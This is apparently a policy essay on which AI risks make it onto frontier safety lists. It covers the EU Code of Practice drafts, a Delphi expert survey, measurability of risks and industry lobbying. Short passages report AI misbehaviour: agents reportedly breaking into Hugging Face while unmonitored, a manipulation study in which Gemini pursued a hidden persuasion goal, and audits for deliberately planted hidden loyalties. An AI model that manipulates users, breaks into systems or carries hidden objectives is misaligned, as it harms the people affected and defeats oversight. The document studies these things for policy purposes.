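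| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Risk management and checks for bias in training data | The duties fall on whoever builds the hiring or benefits tool, who often can't change the model inside it |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Assessments of risks to fundamental rights | Covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users |
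| Digital Markets Act | Rules for the largest digital companies | Requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not a private landlord's tool for choosing tenants. The rules for high-risk tools may not apply yet, because the Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025.

The drafters could have based a better argument on the EU's equality directives, which neither side discussed in detail. An employer can be liable for a hiring test that puts older people or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. But a rejected applicant seldom knows which model screened their CV. The employer can stop using a biased model, but usually can't retrain it.

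The developer can fix the bias. Bone and colleagues studied intermediate versions of one model family, Olmo, and found that the age bias grew when the developer trained the model on example answers. This supports the argument in *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from campaigners and academics, that risks to fundamental rights arise partly from how developers train their models. Other laws may therefore work well for compensating victims, but they are poorly suited to fixing a bias that a thousand employers have bought from the same developer.

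The drafters have a stronger case on the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Bone and colleagues found bias in ten fairly small models, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to the most advanced ones. CDT replied that the number of people a model reaches should also count. It cited Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", and international approaches have identified "harmful bias and discrimination" as something that needs attention.

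Recital 110 supports CDT's position but doesn't settle the question. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that the Act's lead negotiators also took CDT's side in a public letter, though courts usually give such letters much less weight than the text the legislature passed.

The passage makes the drafters' selection look inconsistent. They cited it as a basis for the four specified risks, all of which have some counterpart in its list of international concerns. That list also includes discrimination and harm to privacy, but they specified neither as a separate risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace the passage to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which also includes bias. The European Commission has given "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk.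 International agreement is therefore hardly a reason to specify manipulation but not discrimination.

CDT also argued that some discrimination does come from advanced capabilities. It cited a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English and had them predict the writers' jobs. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it.

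That result comes from models released before 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It is evidence that one form of discrimination can grow with a model's size, and under the Code, such growth counts in favour of listing a risk. But smaller models were prejudiced too, so the result doesn't show that the risk is specific to the most advanced ones.

The final Code is somewhat stronger than the draft CDT criticised. It puts discrimination in the second tier, which developers must at least consider. If they decide it is a systemic risk, they can judge it by something other than a model's capabilities, which makes sense for a bias. But the chairs who led the drafting still want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", as they say in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer who agrees with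 them will probably conclude that discrimination doesn't qualify.

The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that gaps in the Code would not relieve developers of their duty to assess systemic risks. That duty would not lead a developer to assess discrimination if the developer had decided, in good faith, that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

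### Reasons to keep it off the list

Release thresholds work poorly for discrimination. Developers can say that a model must not help a novice make a nerve agent, but every model probably has some bias, as do human recruiters. A strict threshold could block all models, including some that are fairer than the people they replace, while a lenient one would achieve little.

People also disagree about which differences are unfair. Some would want developers to remove the slight preference for Black and female candidates that Bone and colleagues found, while others would see it as a modest correction for discrimination elsewhere. If regulators could block a model for unfair differences, each new government might change the standard. People don't have a comparable disagreement about whether plague is bad. A safety regime built to prevent mass deaths could lose political support if it also had to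 settle arguments about fair hiring.

Courts can correct discrimination more easily than anyone can undo a pandemic. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted well over a decade, and compensation can't restore the years that children spent in care.

Existing law may also be less dependable than this argument implies. In 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the US legal doctrine that treats unequal results as possible discrimination even when nobody intended to discriminate. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance seems to let vendors combine data from different employers, which would have hidden the bias they found at pymetrics.

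### Counting harm in rights

Apartheid denied most South Africans the vote and restricted where they could live and work for more than four decades. A threshold based on deaths in a single incident would miss nearly all of that harm, yet few people would hesitate to call apartheid a catastrophe. Discrimination can therefore be catastrophic in principle even if it kills nobody.

A workable definition would have to account for how much discrimination restricts a person's life as well as how many people it affects. Losing one job interview is a minor harm even if it happens to a million people. It would be catastrophic for a large group to lose access to most jobs, homes, loans or public support across a country for years, with no court able or willing to restore it.

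The hiring evidence falls far short of that. The Dutch scandal comes closer for the families involved, but it affected tens of thousands of people in one benefits system, and parliament and the courts eventually stopped it. A government that deliberately used AI to deny a minority work and housing could cause such a catastrophe, and it would probably need mass surveillance and weakened courts to sustain the policy. Narrow entries on surveillance and concentration of power would cover much of that danger.

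Regulators should address unintended bias through compulsory testing instead of a release threshold. Each developer could run the same set of fictional job, loan and benefit applications through its model and publish the pass rates by age, sex and ethnicity. A regulator could then compare the individual decisions, as Bone and colleagues did, to find out whether competing models reject the same people, which no single developer or employer could discover alone.

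## Do experts rate the omitted risks as smaller than the listed ones?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 people who work on AI risks rated dangers as different as biased hiring and an engineered plague on the same scale. They considered concentration of power about as likely to end in catastrophe as AI that pursues its own goals, and rated it only slightly below weapons and cyberattacks. The individual percentages deserve little trust, partly because the study counts $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, but few other studies compare listed and omitted risks directly.

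### How the experts gave their ratings

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

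The experts considered 24 risks, but each estimated probabilities only for those in their own field. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy, so a risk could be catastrophic without killing anyone. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level any of those harms reached, according to the results dashboard of MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

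Experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe. The environmental harm figures and the mitigated figure for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land.

| Category in the study | On the standard list? | Business as usual | With mitigation |
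|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | No | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Yes, as loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | No | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | No | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | No | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | Above 11% | 11% |
| Discrimination | No | At least 5% | 5–10% |
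| Loss of privacy | No | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | No | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | No | At least 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges in the last four rows follow from the study's findings that, with mitigation, only five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. "Dangerous capabilities" nearly summarizes the standard list, since it covers AI that is good at deception, weapons design, persuasion, hacking or copying itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states, which is better understood as a cause of other harms.

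Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% are not on the standard list: power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Mitigation cut the estimate by over 40% for weapons and cyberattacks, but by a little under 40% for power centralization and about 30% for environmental harm. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are well placed to benefit from it.

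The study can't show whether power centralization is less dangerous than weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% confidence intervals under business as usual are 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, so they mostly overlap. The average severity scores are even closer, at 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5.

People may study a risk because it worries them, which is a problem when only they estimate it. Only 80 of the experts counted power centralization as part of their field, and 84 counted weapons and cyberattacks. But all 272 could pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% (about 73 people), and power centralization ranked second, chosen by 23.5% (about 64). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%. The high rating for power centralization therefore doesn't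 come only from its specialists.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equally catastrophic, which would value a life at $100,000. When American transport regulators decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13 trillion, or 130 times the study's financial threshold. An economic risk can therefore count as a catastrophe much more easily than a deadly one.

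The financial threshold of $100 billion is low. If AI kept 400,000 people who earn $50,000 a year out of work at any one time, the lost wages would reach it in five years. That is only about one in 9,000 of the world's workers. An expert who applied the threshold literally should have considered a catastrophe very likely, but the average estimate with mitigation was only 11%, so most of the experts must have had something much worse in mind.

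The wording of the scale may explain this. It defines catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse" and gives a range that starts at $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Some experts may have relied on the figure and others on the words, in which case they were estimating very different events.

Environmental harm has the same difficulty, and only 34 experts said it was in their field. The concern is mainly the electricity that data centres use, which the International Energy Agency expects to more than double worldwide by 2030, PPC Land reports. If AI's share of this electricity use causes 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, five years of emissions would do $114 billion of damage, based on the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 per tonne. That is a serious cost, but it is spread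 over the whole world and many decades. The study describes an environmental catastrophe as "continental-scale devastation", which data centres are very unlikely to cause by 2030.

These calculations add up losses over five years, and some of the experts did the same. One wrote that even with mitigation, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, the catastrophic threshold spread over five years. Another applied the same yearly figure to false information and estimated that scams cost about $10 billion a year in Australia alone. Australians reported losing only about a fifth of that in 2024, and the study has a separate category for fraud. The single-incident rule in the state laws would exclude all of this cumulative harm.

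The thresholds for other kinds of harm are uneven too:

| Kind of harm | "Severe" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "Apartheid-like conditions" | Systemic oppression "at global scale" |
| Privacy | Widespread surveillance of a society | A "total surveillance state" |
| Democracy | "Authoritarian takeover" | Global democratic collapse, or "authoritarian lock-in" |
| Infrastructure | Several cities without power | Several countries without power |

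A single total surveillance state counts as a catastrophe, although apartheid in a single country does not. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day, and few people died. If AI had caused that blackout, an expert could have rated it catastrophic, even though a disaster that killed 900,000 people would count only as severe.

The unevenness doesn't always favour the omitted risks. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A low financial threshold also raises the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year.

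### Broad categories and averages

The study's definition of power centralization covers "power and resources" that flow to the owners of AI, along with the resulting inequality. This is broad enough to include both a coup and a very profitable chip company. According to PPC Land, one expert extrapolated from the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, which now make up about 38% of its value. Their share was already over a quarter in 2020, so it has not roughly quadrupled in five years, as the expert thought. It is unclear how much of the 18% reflects the risk of someone seizing a government and how much reflects rising share prices.

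Mass surveillance and disinformation share a category, so the surveillance rating can't be separated from the rating for harmful manipulation, which some policies already list. The "loss of privacy" category mostly covers leaked or inferred personal data. One expert classed China's treatment of the Uyghurs as discrimination, though it could just as well have been classed as surveillance.

Experts also had to decide what to compare AI with. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the forum post where one of the researchers announced the results, Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they wouldn't, the experts might be attributing to AI dangers that would exist without it.

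One of the experts had the same difficulty with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates the health of some groups of patients, who then wait longer for transplants, and some die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover. If so, it is unclear how many of the deaths the formula caused. The study gave no general rule for such cases, so some experts may have estimated AI's marginal risk and others the total.

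The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose that 66 of the 80 specialists gave power centralization a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 14 gave it 80%. The average would be 18%, though no specialist gave a figure close to that. These numbers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, and that power centralization was among the risks they disagreed about more.

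The results are also hard to believe when taken together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap. A pathogen designed with AI, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The overlap is a fair defence, but it also means a category can get a high rating because it shares its worst scenarios with others.

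### Forecasters and other surveys

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their own experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Most of the lower estimates come from a 2022 tournament that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and did not count financial losses of any size. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the forecasters. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a good forecasting record, which is a reason to discount all the Delphi figures. But if specialists in every field exaggerate by about the same amount, the order of the risks would stay the same. The tournament results can't be used to check that order because they cover AI as a whole.

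Saeri and colleagues find some reassurance in estimates from forecasting platforms, which they consider broadly consistent with their own, within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question offers only weak support because its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs.

A better comparison comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. These researchers build AI and mostly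 don't specialise in its risks, so they are less likely than the Delphi panel to have joined the survey because they were worried. But their answers don't show how probable they think each scenario is, since a person can be extremely concerned about an event either because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

Public surveys seldom ask about the listed risks. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55% of American adults and 55% of AI experts were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Job losses worried 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts. These results show that people care about some of the omitted risks, but Pew didn't ask whether they consider them larger than the risk of a plague.

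The conclusions of research reviews depend heavily on how they define a catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery. This is far stricter than the Delphi threshold, but surveillance and mass unemployment can both meet it because it counts everyone affected, not just people killed. Grey and Segerie place a permanent totalitarian regime alongside human extinction in their worst category, existential risk, but they don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes are.

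Qiao and colleagues sort risks partly by how soon they cause harm, so on their view a risk may need a different response without being smaller. They think AI's effects on jobs and education are building up slowly, and would monitor them and adjust policy early. For dangers that could be widespread and irreversible, they recommend tests before release and capability thresholds set in advance. They also say the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood.

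### Can past incidents settle it?

Records of past incidents have the advantage of showing harm that really happened. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database had over 1,000 cases by 2025, including self-driving car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased hiring. Ranking risks by number of cases would put discrimination far above biological weapons, but only because small harms are common. Reporting is also uneven, since car crashes make the news while secret surveillance and biased rejections often go unnoticed.

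The MIT Incident Tracker also helps by classifying incidents by severity, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, advises keeping reported incidents separate from predicted risks. The record also provides very little evidence about rare events, because a few years without one are likely whether the risk is large or tiny. If the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power were 18% over five years, or about 3.9% a year, there would still be an 85% chance of seeing none in four years. If it were only 0.1% over five years, the chance of seeing none in four years would be 99.9%.

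Incident records are more useful for infrastructure accidents and discrimination, where small failures happen often enough to study, than for coups and engineered pandemics, which may not be preceded by smaller incidents. If AI failures in control rooms became more frequent and affected more people each year, that would be a good reason to expect a large one.

### How the candidates compare

The table compares each candidate with the risks on the standard list. It also includes unemployment and environmental harm, the two other omitted risks that the Delphi experts rated highly.

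| Candidate | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | As large as a listed risk | Near the top both in the probability estimates and among the concerns of the whole panel |
| Mass surveillance | Not comparable | The Delphi study combines it with disinformation |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not comparable | Five years is too short for a process that may take decades |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Smaller | The closest category is below 10% with mitigation, and covers failures of every kind |
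| Large-scale discrimination | Smaller | Below 10% with mitigation, even though experts could add up losses over five years |
| Unemployment | Not comparable | The financial threshold is too low |
| Environmental harm | Not comparable | The same low threshold, and very few specialists |

The experts' judgment about concentration of power applies to the broad category, since nobody asked them about coups alone. That judgment depends only partly on the $100 billion threshold, because they also picked their three main concerns without using a threshold.

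Experts rated the omitted risks as smaller than weapons and cyberattacks, which remained at 12% with mitigation. Infrastructure accidents and discrimination could still be as large as AI misalignment, at 9%. The case that discrimination is smaller is also weaker than it looks, because the scale counted it as catastrophic in its own right only if oppression was worldwide.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives some reason to expect that experts would rate the risk of mass surveillance as high if asked about it separately. A separate question about gradual disempowerment would also need a longer time horizon. The nearest category, loss of human agency, covers both a society that hands its decisions to AI and a person who has stopped thinking for themselves. Some experts may have counted the social version under power centralization instead, and Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues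 to explain why power centralization is so hard to reduce.

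## Are risks listed because they can be measured?

In the Delphi study, experts rated concentration of power almost as highly as weapons and cyberattacks, so the size of the risk alone can't explain why it is off the standard list. It may also be missing because developers have no good way to measure it.

In the strict version of this explanation, a risk gets onto the list only if developers can test a model for it before release. In a looser version, testable risks attract more attention, so they are more likely to be listed.

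Two companies have written something close to the strict version into their rules. OpenAI made "measurable" one of its five criteria in 2025, and Meta's framework from the same year requires a threat scenario that the company can simulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues for the looser version. It points out that a catastrophe is easy to picture and a dangerous answer is easy to copy and inspect, while a slow change in how people think leaves no such record. The cause of such a change is also unclear, since someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may have started using it because they were already lonely. To measure the change, researchers must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a period.

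Measurement is only one of three reasons Li and colleagues give for the neglect of harm from repeated use. Their argument fits gradual disempowerment much better than coups, because coups don't come from repeated use and are about as vivid as plagues.

### Why thresholds need tests

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The company tests its models against "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, usually stronger safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level, they can adjust the alert threshold instead.

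Without a test, managers would have to decide whether a model was dangerous just before its release, when a delay costs most and they have the strongest incentive to be optimistic. Agreeing in advance on a score that triggers action makes it harder for them to talk themselves out of acting.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI seems to have dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories because it couldn't measure the risk. It removed the category in April 2025, in the same document that made measurability a condition for tracking. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher also thought persuasion was a less clear-cut danger than weapons or hacking. For instance, chatbots have led people to question conspiracy theories.

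But OpenAI had been measuring persuasion. The *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, rated the model "medium" for persuasion risk, the same as for CBRN weapons. In one test, the model tried to talk another AI model into giving it money, which is a doubtful measure of whether it could swing an election. When OpenAI dropped the category two months later, it cited its definition of severe harm and didn't single out measurement.

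OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear weapons in the same revision is better evidence for the strict version. OpenAI dropped them partly because nobody can fully study their development "outside a classified context". It also mentioned physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

Within five months, Google had made the opposite decision about a risk much like persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had built a new suite of evaluations for it.

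*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests for harmful manipulation. The researchers asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. In half of these conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, people gave their views again and decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

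In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions beat the cards on three of four outcomes, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. The instructed version would have scored more than three times as high on a test that counted manipulative replies, although it was not clearly better at changing minds.

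The results also varied by subject and country. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't test in one country and assume the result holds elsewhere. The study counted people whom the model had persuaded with good arguments. Researchers can't ethically do participants serious harm, so a study like this can't show how a model would perform in a real campaign to subvert an election.

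Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations as a basis for testing its models. Yet in April 2026 Google still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and research on the severe risk "nascent".

### Where the explanation fails

The table compares tests that developers can run on a model with the harm that people have already seen from AI.

| Risk | Tests of the model | Harm so far | On the standard list? |
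|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Many | No known mass-casualty attack | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Few outside classified work | No known attack | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Many | Frequent | Yes |
| Loss of control | Exploratory, except for self-improvement | Incidents with limited damage | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory | Influence campaigns of uncertain effect | On some lists |
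| Large-scale discrimination | Many | Well documented | No |
| Mass surveillance | A few | Documented, especially in China | No |
| Concentration of power | A few, for hidden loyalties | No known AI-enabled coup | No |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Few | Small | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | None for a whole society | Disputed | No |

Measurability can't be a strict requirement for listing a risk, because the EU's list includes nuclear weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and there are no mature tests for the first two or for most of the third. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and says the same of its loss-of-control tiers outside self-improvement. The EU listed these risks first and left developers to work out how to assess them.

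Discrimination is consistent with the strict version, in which a risk must be testable to be listed but testable risks can still be left off. It is harder to reconcile with the looser version. Researchers have published tests for bias in language models since at least 2018. One of the best known, BBQ, has more than 58,000 questions, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have reported their models' scores on it. The drafters of the EU Code still moved discrimination to the second tier, and they did not give a lack of tests as a reason.

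Surveillance can also be tested for, even though it is left off the standard list. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich had language models read people's Reddit comments and guess details such as where the writers lived and what they earned. The best model was right about 85% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless names unlawful surveillance as a prominent risk that company frameworks emphasize less.

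Risks can also get attention before good tests for them exist. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, covered weapons and autonomous AI, although the company conceded that evaluations were "fundamentally difficult". Many of today's tests for those risks came later. If companies had spent as much on tests for surveillance, that risk might now look very measurable.

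Measurability therefore explains which risks OpenAI tracks most closely, but it doesn't explain the whole standard list well. Even at OpenAI, "measurable" means that staff can measure what a model can do, not the harm that results, since nobody has ever observed the harm they fear most from biological weapons. If the standard list were based on measured harm, discrimination would be near the top.

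### Do the tests predict harm?

Kasirzadeh compares a safety framework to the statistical models social scientists use to estimate something they can't observe directly. In this comparison, the framework estimates catastrophic risk, mostly from test results. Such a measure is valid if the results track the risk, and reliable if different testers get the same answer.

Biological tests show how hard it is to achieve validity. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 44% of questions about laboratory problems right, twice the average for expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. That summer, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. So few people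 finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. But the model's exam results were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with its help.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reportedly made this mistake even though cyber tests might also be expected to exaggerate models' abilities, since many of them have a model search for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system that nobody is defending.

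Even a perfect capability test would miss much of what determines harm. The chance of an engineered plague also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get materials and how quickly doctors notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

OpenAI already allows for weak tests. It describes its automated evaluations as proxies and also uses expert judgement. In 2025 it applied its stricter biological safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it tightened its rules for Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An omitted risk shouldn't need better measurements than the listed risks have in order to be added.

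### Measures for the omitted risks

The table gives one possible measure for each of the five omitted risks. The triggers are invented examples, and a regulator would need evidence before choosing real ones.

| Risk | What to measure | Example of a trigger | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Share of deliberately planted loyalties that auditors find | Below 90% | Developer |
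| Mass surveillance | Cost of identifying a fictional person from scattered records | Below $1 | Developer |
| Gradual disempowerment | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Falls ten points in five years | Government |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | People who would lose an essential service if one model failed | One million | Developer and regulator |
| Large-scale discrimination | Pass rates for otherwise identical fictional applicants | One group's rate is below 80% of another's | Developer and regulator |

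Auditors can't measure how many hidden loyalties they have missed in real models, but they can practise on models in which someone has planted one. In an Anthropic experiment published in March 2025, three of four teams found an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a model. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

Practice results can be used to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden loyalty. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden loyalty, and auditors find 60% of those planted in practice and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would then lower the chance only from 1% to about 0.4%. A developer could set a minimum detection rate and keep a model out of military use until its auditors reached that rate. But a real plotter might hide a loyalty better than the people running the practice did.

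The surveillance trigger has a different problem because today's models may already meet it. It could still require a developer to check for customers who process private messages in bulk, while keeping the model available to everyone else.

Market concentration is easy to calculate but a poor measure of the danger of a coup. American competition authorities measure it by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, and their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market contributes 6,889 on its own, so the market is already far above that threshold, and would be whether or not anyone was planning to seize power.

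Economic dependence is harder to measure. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months of 2025. That could mean people were becoming dependent on AI or just found it convenient. The figures also cover only one company's users, and even a complete count wouldn't show whether people could still do the work themselves.

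Governments can, however, set thresholds for society-wide statistics. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Economists could test that rule against decades of recessions, and it still seems to have given a false alarm in 2024. A threshold for gradual disempowerment couldn't be tested this way because there are no past cases. A fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages could reasonably trigger a public inquiry, but it would be weak grounds for banning an AI model.

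### Should a risk have to be measurable?

The best defence of the condition is that a duty has little force if nobody can check compliance. If the EU ordered developers to prevent gradual disempowerment, a careful company and a careless one could file equally reassuring reports, and a regulator would struggle to tell which was which. With a shared test, the regulator could rerun it to check each company's results.

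However, a regulator can check what a company has done about a risk even if nobody can measure the risk itself. Central banks do this with stress tests. They invent a severe recession, make each bank estimate its losses, and can require more capital from banks that would be left too weak. They don't need to know how likely that recession is. The EU could similarly give developers a scenario in which a minister orders an AI system to ignore a court, and have independent experts judge whether each company's safeguards would hold.

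Developers can also watch what happens after release, as OpenAI prefers to do for manipulation. An influence campaign involves many accounts and messages that no test of the model would reveal. One of Google's thresholds already depends on a model's actual effects. A model crosses it once its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates.

For higher levels of danger, Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle, which would require developers to provide much stronger evidence of safety before release. That could work for a narrow danger such as hidden loyalties. But it could block every model if applied to gradual disempowerment, since no developer can prove that its model won't contribute. Li and colleagues propose a milder response to uncertainty, designing better studies instead of automatically giving the risk a lower priority. Expert judgement and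 scenarios are therefore enough to justify requiring studies, audits or monitoring, but a ban on release needs stronger evidence.

Monitoring also has a weakness if a company switches it on only for models it already believes to be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for more of its training and testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch manipulation or surveillance should run it on every widely used model, including those that did nothing alarming in tests.

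## Did industry preference shape the list?

In early 2025, the EU Code's drafters removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, although developers already had tests for it. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change, which is the best-documented sign that companies influenced the list. But lobbying over the drafts can't explain why the Code doesn't require developers to assess the other four candidates, because no draft required that.

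### Four versions in eight months

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others.

A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks, including discrimination. The discrimination entry now covered models used in high-stakes automated decisions and models that passed illegal patterns on to many other products, but not deliberate misuse. The draft also created a weaker tier of "additional risks for consideration", which signatories had to think about but could decide not to treat as systemic.

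The demotion of discrimination came in the third draft, in March 2025, not in this one, where *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) places it. The third draft kept only four risks as mandatory, the same four that are in the final Code. Developers had to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities. CDT pointed out that outside assessors had to examine only the risks a developer had identified. If a developer left out discrimination, no assessor would have had to object.

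The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025) kept the four risks and put discrimination in the second tier, which signatories must consider but can still dismiss. Torchio and Goodger are too generous when they welcome this as the end of the hierarchy of risks.

| Candidate | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Example to draw upon |
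| Mass surveillance | Optional, named alongside privacy | Weaker tier, named alongside privacy | Privacy only |
| Gradual disempowerment | Optional, as harm to "human agency" | Weaker tier, as harm to "human agency" | General wording on society |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Optional | Weaker tier, including malfunctions and reliance on a few models | Example to draw upon |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Example to draw upon |

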